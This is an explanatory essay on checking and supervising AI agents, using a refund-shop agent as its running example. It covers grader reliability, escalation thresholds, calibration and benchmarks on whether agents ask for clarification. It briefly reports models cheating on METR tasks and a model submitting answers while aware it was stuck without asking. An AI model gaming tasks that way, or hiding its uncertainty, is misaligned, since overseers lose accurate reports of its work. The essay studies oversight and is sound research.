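Writing better instructions for a model grader helps only if the grader follows them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the meaning of the grading criteria without changing the answers. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict each time. This happened in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Meta's LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so poorly reversed criteria could explain some of the failures, though probably not most.

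One response is to give the grader tools, so it can open the order or look up the delivery date instead of relying on the agent's account. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such graders, compares five of them on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly concern which answer people prefer, so the results may be weak evidence of how well a grader with tools would check a refund.

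The shop can test whichever grader it chooses as Im did, by having people label a sample of cases without seeing the grader's verdicts, then counting how many cases the grader wrongly passed and how many it wrongly failed. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for users of model graders, includes questions about whether the test set contains hard cases, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect.

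### Criteria change once people see the results

Shankar and colleagues found that people have trouble finishing their criteria before they grade any outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and the user edits them. The user then marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the automatic checks that best match those marks.

The nine practitioners tried it on a model that had to identify and describe up to three well-known people, places or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

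Another criterion was that the output should not contain hashtags. One participant took this to mean that the model should ignore #Nike, and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked only for the hashtag character. A third participant said about such choices, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. This resembles Hart's argument about the toy car in the park, since the rule's author may have no settled aim until the case comes up. Shankar and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with courts, and they doubt that more time would have let the participants settle their criteria permanently.

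A study of nine people, each working for up to 40 minutes on a task most had not chosen, can't show how often this happens in companies or whether it eventually stops. Later research gives the idea some support. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, although experts in a field could state many detailed criteria beforehand. The paper raises the question of whether people in such studies discover what they really want or merely react to the outputs in front of them.

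Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested how consistently people rate the same idea over time. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated one set of research ideas and then another, typically about three weeks later. One idea appeared in both sets without the participants' knowledge. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. But individual scores moved so much that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be good evidence of a real change of mind. The relative importance of originality, feasibility and the other criteria stayed much the same.

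This suggests noise in people's grades more than a shift in their standards in a particular direction. The noise matters for anyone who tunes a system to one round of human grades. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model to the first round of grades and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how the same people had re-rated the repeated idea.

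The refund shop should therefore expect to revise its criteria, but revising them makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose the staff read some of the 780 successes, find the nephew's case and add a criterion that damaged goods must lead to a replacement or a refund. When they regrade the same 1,000 requests, 40 of the successes fail, so the agent's score falls from 78% to 74% although its work hasn't changed. If next month's version scores 76% under the new criteria, it is better than the old one, but a manager who remembers the 78% will think it is worse.

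The staff also risk loosening a criterion because the agent keeps failing it. The two practitioners who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or grown used to the model's mistakes. This is easier to judge later if the staff keep the original grades and write down why they changed each one, as Im did after the two labellers discussed their disagreements. They can also try the revised criteria on conversations nobody has read yet.

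### What companies do

The most detailed evidence on how companies check their agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, of which 14 were in full use and six in pilots. They also ran an online survey from July to October that drew 306 valid responses from people who build agents. Most of their analysis concerns the 86 responses about systems that were explicitly in use or in a pilot. (The abstract of the version for the ICML conference mentions only these 86.)

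Few of the study's best-known percentages cover all 86 systems or all 306 people surveyed, because every question was optional and the questions about checking were in a second part that respondents could skip.

| Finding | Who it describes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 74% use human checking | 31 survey respondents | 23 |
| 52% use model graders or similar methods | The same 31 | 16 |
| 42% use rule-based checks | The same 31 | 13 |
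| 68% allow at most ten steps before the user must step in | 60 survey respondents | 41 |
| 75% have no benchmark of their own | 20 interviewed teams | 15 |

The first figure shows that about three quarters of 31 teams used some human checking, but not how many relied on it most. Pan and colleagues summarise it by saying that 74% of the agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The survey question doesn't quite support this, because respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. A team that relied on automatic checks and occasionally asked an expert would count, as would a team that had people attack the system before launch to look for weaknesses.

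The 68% figure for steps shows that most of these agents worked in short stretches, but not that their deployers supervised each stretch. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user, and they defined the user as whoever uses the system directly, which could be an employee, a customer or another program. The refund agent, which stops to ask the customer for approval, would count as an agent that soon needs human input, although nobody at the shop is watching it. Nearly half of the 60 (47%) allowed no more than four steps. Agents still in development or built for research tended to have longer limits.

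Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built a benchmark, meaning a selected set of tasks with expected results. One team had experts write the correct answers from scratch, and the other four adapted existing material such as logs, support tickets and software tests. Teams in quite different fields followed a similar routine. They started with a small set of trusted questions and answers, collected real interactions and had experts review additions to the set.

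The other 15 teams relied on users' feedback, monitoring the agent at work and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. Some had good reasons. In regulated fields, where little public data exists, collecting and labelling cases took months. One company adapted its agents so heavily to each client that a shared benchmark would have been of little use. Some results also take a long time to appear. Tests can check a programming agent's code, but a team with an insurance agent learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

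All of the interviewed teams that used model graders also had people review the output. On two of these teams, the grader gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is important because a grader can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, as Im's was about the cancelled booking.

Companies also seem to prefer aims that are easy to measure. Of 66 survey respondents, 80% said they had built their agent to raise productivity, and 12% named reducing risk. Teams commonly measured productivity by how long a task took from start to finish. Of those who answered a question about alternatives, about 39% had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work, and another 26% said there was nothing to compare it with. A team that has made no such comparison may know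 that its agent succeeds 78% of the time but not whether its staff used to succeed 70% or 95% of the time.

Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. They looked for agents that had reached real users, so failed projects are largely missing. The study is good evidence of how some fairly successful teams worked in 2025, before the current generation of models.

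### When the criteria are wrong

A benchmark can have an answer key, plenty of cases and an automatic grader and still give the wrong result. SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely used benchmarks of programming ability. It gives a model real problems from software projects and runs tests on the model's code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

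OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems were faulty in this way, and a model could lose marks for solving them correctly. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. Nobody knows how large either error is for a particular model, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

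For METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the difficulty was in defining success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Presumably the lowest figure counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. This choice, much like the shop's choice about escalations, changed the estimate by a factor of at least 23. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

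Counting the wrong thing accurately is harder to notice, because nothing in the data looks faulty. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). The extra code was not necessarily worthless, since downloads may take longer to respond, or people may want only so much new software. But a company that judged its AI tools by coding activity could have reported six times the gain of one that counted releases, and neither number would have measured whether anyone wanted the software.

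## Which cases should go to a person?

Grading closed conversations shows the shop how often its agent fails, but only after the agent has paid the refund or turned the customer away. To prevent a mistake, someone has to review the case before the agent acts. The staff have time to review only a small share of cases, so the shop needs an oversight policy for choosing the cases where a person would help most.

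### Why a case becomes an exception

An agent may need a person for several quite different reasons:

| Cause | Example in the shop | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | A refund above $200 | A fixed rule |
| High or irreversible stakes | A bank transfer that the shop can't recall | A fixed rule, if staff have listed the action |
| A request for a human | "Can I talk to somebody?" | Mostly a fixed rule |
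| Conflicting sources | The carrier and the order page give different delivery dates | A fixed rule for known records, otherwise the agent's judgement |
| Unclear policy | A damaged gift, two days late | Mostly the agent's judgement |
| Low confidence | A photograph that may show a crack or a shadow | The agent's judgement |

Cases where the agent lacks authority are the easiest to catch, because staff decide what the agent may do. The payment software can compare each refund with the $200 limit and block anything larger, however confident the agent is. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for assessing company agents, gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send it until the required people have approved it. Sure offers no evidence of how well the framework works in practice.

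A program that transfers every customer who writes the word "human" would also transfer one who writes "no need to bother a human". *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that avoids this mistake by treating signals from a single message only as proposals for a transfer. Ordinary software counts the customer's requests for a human over the conversation, and a fixed rule then determines whether the customer is transferred.

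Software can also compare two delivery dates, but it would struggle to notice that the lamp in the photograph isn't the lamp in the order, so the shop depends on the agent for that. Gaps in the policy are even harder for software to detect, because anyone who had foreseen a gap could have written the missing policy. But staff who suspect a gap can send a whole category of cases, such as all damaged gifts, to a person without first deciding how to treat them.

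Where the shop relies on the agent's judgement, it needs to know how many exceptions the agent misses and how many routine cases it passes on. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an agent that decides when to hand distressed customers to staff. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 requests were exceptions, an agent with 90% recall would pass on 45 of them and miss five. With 90% precision, it would also pass on five routine requests. But the paper's main accuracy result comes from synthetic scenarios, and real customers may be harder to read.

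### When a review is worth its cost

When no fixed rule settles a case, the shop can compare the cost of letting the agent decide with the cost of asking a person. Let p be the chance that the agent is right about the case, r the chance that a person would be right, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of a review.

If the agent decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a person decides, it is (1 − r)L + c, because people make mistakes too and the shop pays for their time. The shop should therefore escalate when (1 − p)L is greater than (1 − r)L + c, which simplifies to:

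(r − p)L > c

The left side is what the shop gains on average from the person's better judgement. Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives a threshold for p, the agent's chance of being right. The shop should escalate when p is below r − c/L.

Suppose an error costs the shop $200, a review costs $6 and staff are right 97% of the time. The threshold is 0.97 − 6/200 = 0.94, so a case should go to a person if the agent's chance of being right is below 94%. If that chance is 90%, leaving the case to the agent costs $20 on average. Sending the case to a person costs $12 on average, $6 for the review and $6 for the person's mistakes.

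If staff are right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.87 and the same case should stay with the agent. A person would make just as many mistakes and cost $6 more. (How accurate reviewers really are is a question for experiments.)

| Loss from an error | Threshold if staff are right 97% of the time | Threshold if staff are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| $200 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
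| $2,000 | 0.967 | 0.897 |

The threshold cannot exceed r. For a $2,000 error, cheaper reviews would make almost no difference, but more accurate reviewers would make a large one.

The formula uses the same loss for every error, but wrongly refusing a loyal customer may cost more than wrongly paying one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a version for unequal losses. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects the case if even that loss exceeds the cost of rejection. Suppose a wrong refund costs $60, a wrong refusal costs $200, and there is an 80% chance that the customer isn't owed anything. The expected loss is $48 for paying and $40 for refusing. The agent should refuse if it has to choose, but a $6 review by someone who is nearly always right would be much cheaper.

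The case could also go to a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model partway through, once its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold that changes over time. Suppose the shop had a stronger model that was right 93% of the time and cost 10 cents, and the agent had an 85% chance of being right. For a $200 error, the expected costs are $30 for the agent, $14.10 for the stronger model and $12 for a person who is right 97% of the time. For a $100 error, they are $15, $7.10 and $9. On these figures, some cases that would otherwise go to a person should go to the stronger model, but a person is still the best choice when an error would be more expensive.

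The agent should send the owner any question she has kept for herself or never settled, such as the one about the late, damaged gift, however high p is, because the agent doesn't have the authority to decide it.

### Rejecting cases and deferring to people

Engineers were working on this problem long before language models. Chow (1957) assigned weights to a character-recognition system's errors, rejections and correct readings, then looked for the design with the lowest expected cost. Chow (1970) studied the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases rejected. Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, is to reject a case when the probability of the system's best answer is no higher than one minus the cost of rejection, with the loss from an error set at one. The shop's rule is the same if the reviewer never makes a mistake. With a $6 review and a $200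 error, the threshold would be 0.97.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for a person who is sometimes wrong. If all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as a penalty for the expert's errors plus a fixed penalty for asking. This is the shop's (1 − r)L + c in different notation.

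The expert may also know something the model does not. The warehouse colleague who knows which lamps were shipped without padding is much more reliable than the agent on those lamps and no better on others. The agent has to recognise these cases without knowing what she knows. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from records of the expert's past decisions, so it can learn where the expert is more reliable if those cases are related to something in the model's input, such as the shipping date.

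They also explain why it may be a mistake to train a model first and decide afterwards when it should defer. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert handles the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The example depends on a model too simple to learn both groups, so it probably matters less for a large language model, although a more capable model would still have no information about the padding.

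### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the shop tries two agents on the same 1,000 requests, and each handles 800 of them correctly. For each agent, staff review the 300 cases where it was least confident and make no mistakes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 200 |
| Cases reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Errors among the reviewed cases | 150 | 60 |
| Errors left | 50 | 140 |
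| Correct after review | 95% | 86% |

Staff do the same amount of work for both agents but catch two and a half times as many errors with Agent A. Using Agent B's confidence to choose cases is no better than picking them at random. Staff would expect to find 60 errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, because a random 30% of the cases contains, on average, 30% of the errors.

An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right, but this doesn't guarantee that its confidence will help staff choose which cases to review. If Agent B is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but the shop can't tell one case from another. A badly calibrated agent can still be useful. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence on easy cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and 90% on hard ones, where it is right 60%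 of the time. It is too confident about both, but staff who have tested it on old cases can review every case where it reports less than 95% confidence.

The shop therefore needs an agent whose confidence puts the doubtful cases in roughly the right order. If the shop wants to use the agent's stated confidence directly in the formula, that confidence must also be calibrated.

### READY, a test on clinical audits

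In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much review different agents need to reach the same reliability. They work at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services and so has a commercial interest in persuading deployers that ordinary benchmark scores are not enough. Several of them also built the benchmark they used.

Each agent received a patient's medical record and a question about it, such as whether someone in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no, indeterminate because there was too little data, or indeterminate because the case was medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence as a percentage. Under the main rule, a case was a success if the agent's answer matched the reference answer.

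Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on the same 750 cases and split the cases at random into two halves. On the first half, they looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest cases to review while meeting a reliability target. Reliability here is the share of cases that end with the right verdict, whether the agent or a reviewer gives it. They then tested the same threshold on the other 375 cases.

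An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Thresholds that work well on one set of cases often do worse on another, so the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target when setting thresholds on the first half of the cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin, compared with only 46% without it.

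OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of the second half and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. The target applied to the lower bound, so estimated reliability was higher, at 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5.

Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference in review to the quality of the agents' confidence. If one picks a right and a wrong answer at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. The published percentages also allow a rough count of the errors in the second half:

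| Second half, 375 cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 115 | 93 |
| Cases sent to review | 147 | 111 |
| Errors among those cases | 65 | 50 |
| Errors not sent to review | 50 | 43 |

A random selection of the same size would have included about 45 of GPT-5.4's errors and 28 of Sonnet 5's. Both agents' confidence therefore helped identify errors, but much less well than the imaginary Agent A's.

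The counts also show that the two agents were less evenly matched than their first scores suggest. In the second half, Sonnet 5 was right on about 75% of cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%. This difference explains part of Sonnet 5's higher reliability after review, but not the choice of thresholds, which the researchers made using the first half.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy and the ability to rank cases were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). Better ranking also didn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers best and had the same accuracy on the first half as MiniMax-M3 (66.4%), yet 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. An agent that gives many answers the same confidence can only send them to review together, so the lowest threshold that worked for Qwen-3.7-Plus raised its estimated reliability to 87.4%, well above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro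 used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement without sending every case to review.

Setting the target on the lower bound guards against relying on a model whose true reliability may be too low. GLM-5.2's result looked best, with an estimated reliability of 76.2% and just 10.9% of cases sent to review, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so the researchers couldn't rule out that its true reliability was below the target.

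Small increases in the target required much more review. Raising it from 76% to 80% increased the share of cases needing review to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 59.2% for GPT-5.4. At 85%, more than 90% of cases needed review for every system.

### The reviewers in READY were imaginary

Nobody reviewed the cases that the agents escalated. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which meant that no policy could be more than 90% reliable. They then repeated the analysis with reviewers who were right 80% or 100% of the time. Averaged over all systems and targets, the share of cases sent to review was 76.3% when reviewers were assumed to be right 80% of the time, 53.0% at 90%, and 38.9% at 100%.

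When reviewers are less accurate, a deployer with a fixed reliability target has to buy more reviews, because each one corrects fewer errors. Under the escalation formula, which sets a fixed price for errors instead, the deployer should buy fewer, because each review is worth less.

Assuming 90% accuracy for every reviewed case may also be too simple, because an agent escalates the cases it finds difficult, and people may find many of the same ones difficult. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may depend on which cases they receive. If the shop's staff are right on 97% of all refunds but only 88% of the ones the agent escalates, the threshold for a $200 error should be 0.85 for those cases.

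The researchers also tried a policy that sent every indeterminate verdict to a person and used the agent's confidence only for the other verdicts. On average, it needed slightly less review than the policy based on confidence alone, 48.9% against 53.0%. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time, because an indeterminate verdict can be correct. But only 49.3% of the indeterminate verdicts were right, compared with 75.7% of the yes and no verdicts, so the type of verdict was a good warning sign. A crude fixed rule can therefore do about as well as an agent's own confidence, though it would not alert the deployer if indeterminate verdicts became more reliable.

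The results also depend on what counts as success. In about a fifth of the runs (21.9%), the agent's investigation had a serious flaw, sometimes even though the verdict was right. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. GPT-5.4 then needed 46.9% and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%, about half the original gap. (The paper's text calls both of them undeployable on this definition, but its own table shows both qualifying.)

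READY is good evidence that an agent's accuracy doesn't determine how much review it needs. Its exact percentages come from one kind of medical work, using past cases that each had a reference answer. The agents also finished each audit before anyone decided whether to review it, which works for a written verdict but would be too late for a bank transfer.

### When the agent does not know its own chances

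The formula treats p as known, but the shop has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, two of the researchers behind the torn-shirt experiment, prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it further. If the shop's agent overstates its chances by five percentage points, a threshold of 0.94 works like one of 0.89. A case with a true chance of 90% then stays with the agent and costs the shop $20 on average, instead of the $12 a person would cost.

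DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to escalate. The researchers first told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, then calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Two other models were so cautious that their calculated thresholds exceeded 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

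When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, they inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages hid some of the errors. GPT-5-mini appeared to estimate its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loans and 27 points too high on some comments.

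A single threshold can't correct errors in opposite directions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, and the shop could similarly set one for damage claims and another for late returns.

Telling a model how bad a wrong answer is compared with an escalation can help it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju said that a wrong answer was four times as bad, which meant a model should answer only if it was at least 75% confident. GPT-5-mini made the better choice by this standard in 64.7% of cases without this information, and in 87.1% when it had the information and more time to reason. Further training brought a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%, even on a task it wasn't trained on.

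But the trained model was given the relevant accuracy in its instructions. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and when an error was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the formula but not to estimate p. These experiments used yes-or-no predictions and none of 2026's leading models, so the thresholds may not carry over to newer agents, and the shop would have to measure its own.

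### When the cases change

Even a good estimate of p is based on past cases and can become outdated. Suppose fraudsters discover that the shop's agent pays damage claims below $200 if the photograph looks convincing. The agent may remain 97% confident in its decisions on these claims while the share it gets right falls to 70%. Because its confidence stays above the 0.94 threshold, none of these claims will go to a person. Chatrath and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the mix of cases and the version of the agent that they tested. They recommend monitoring after deployment but do not say how to decide when an agent needs retesting.

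The support team also changes as experienced staff leave and temporary workers arrive before Christmas. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory of deferral to settings where the available experts vary. A small shop could simply recalculate r whenever its team changes.

The cost of a review also depends on how busy the team is. In a quiet week, it may be $6 of staff time. In December, a review may also keep the customer waiting for three days. If the shop values that delay at $14, c rises to $20 and the threshold for a $200 error falls from 0.94 to 0.87. Alternatively, the shop could have staff review the 300 cases with the lowest p each week. Mozannar and Sontag describe a related framework, selective classification, which limits the share of rejected cases instead of putting a price on each.

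### Errors the agent is sure about

These checks could all miss the nephew's request about the cracked lamp. Taken literally, the policy calls for a refusal, and the agent may be 99% confident that it should refuse, so no sensible threshold would send the case to a person.

Even Agent A left 50 errors among the 700 cases that nobody reviewed. In READY's second half, about 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 did not send for review were wrong. A higher threshold would send some of these errors to review, but staff would also have to read many more correct decisions.

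The shop can learn about the unreviewed cases with less work by reading a random sample of them. If it reads 35 of Agent A's 700 each week, it will find two or three of the 50 errors on average. This does little for the affected customers, since the agent has already acted. But after ten weeks with a similar caseload, the staff will have seen about 25 confident errors, which may be enough to notice that many involve gifts. They can then send every case involving a damaged gift to a person until the owner decides on a policy.

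The sample also provides the only direct check on p for the cases the agent keeps. If staff read only what the agent escalates, they can measure its error rate only on cases where it has doubts.

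## Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can be good at processing refunds and still fail to notice that it lacks something it needs for a particular one. The refund agent can find the lamp in the records, read the policy and write a polite refusal without recognizing that the shop has no rule for late, damaged gifts. An agent can ask for clarification while it is still working out what to do, whereas an escalation threshold applies only once it has reached a decision.

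Most benchmarks give the agent complete instructions, so they can't measure whether it notices missing information. If the instructions are accidentally incomplete, an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. Two benchmarks from 2026 leave out information on purpose.

### Gaps that appear during the work

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 tasks from older benchmarks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. They work at Scale AI, as do the researchers behind READY. Their annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. About 42% of the resulting problems are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, such as one about "countries in the Middle East". The remaining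 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

The annotators could not use gaps that an experienced developer would fill by habit, such as the usual port number for a web server. The researchers also kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model solved nearly 90% of the time once it had the missing information. An agent that fails such a task therefore probably did not ask for that information.

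Few of the gaps are visible in the request. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of them when it could read the description of a database task and ask questions but could not open the database, and 61% when it could open the database. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The agent asks questions through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing information if the question is about one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

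An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score its questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, with precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

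The next table gives the results for three of the four models in the main experiment. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and field | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
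| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in tasks passed overstates how often agents miss gaps, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. Opus 4.6 passed close to that 36% share of the database tasks, even though it found most of the gaps. The pass rate may still matter more to a deployer, since a refund with one wrong detail can be as bad as a refund with three.

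The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the tasks contained nearly four gaps on average. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to count. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, even though it could have asked for help. This happened in 8 of the 20 database failures that a model grader classed as pursuing the wrong objective. Twenty failures are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that an agent can notice a gap and still not ask about it.

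Newer models do better, at least in programming. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the programming tasks and 27% of the database tasks, compared with about 1% and 17% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's recall in programming was 55%, but no model in the original experiment had reached 40%.

### Teaching a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained from 0 to 1 point, equal to the share of gaps it had found.

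With these numbers, and leaving aside the reward at the end, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, because 0.3 × 25% equals 0.1 × 75%. If the penalty were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the chance would have to be above 50%, which might suit a deployer whose staff have little time for questions. The reward at the end lowers both thresholds.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks in each field and tested it on 30 others. The trained model found more gaps, asked a smaller share of irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise what it could not work out alone.

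The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that models ask poorly partly because nobody has trained them to ask well. Each field has only thirty test tasks. The same annotation process produced the gaps in both fields, so the model may have learned what sort of gap to expect from this benchmark. Every task also contains at least three gaps, so a model trained on them could learn that there is always something to ask about. The benchmark has no complete tasks that would reveal whether a model asks needless questions.

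### Unclear goals, sources and limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares complete and incomplete instructions for the same work. It adapts 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions, scheduling a meeting and compiling a sales report, and has seven versions of each. One version has complete instructions. In each of the other six, either the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do) are ambiguous or missing.

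In the complete version of one task, the instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the request includes the file's location and what the agent must not open, but not what to produce.

Huang and colleagues tested five models: DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). A harness is the software around a model that selects what the model sees and carries out its tool calls. They ran each combination of task, version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the task and followed every constraint in the complete version, including any it had never seen.

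| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
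| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal, which is the hardest gap to overlook. In one run of the folder-permissions task without a goal, GLM-5.3 wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." Agents asked least when the limits on their actions were unclear. An agent can keep working without knowing those limits.

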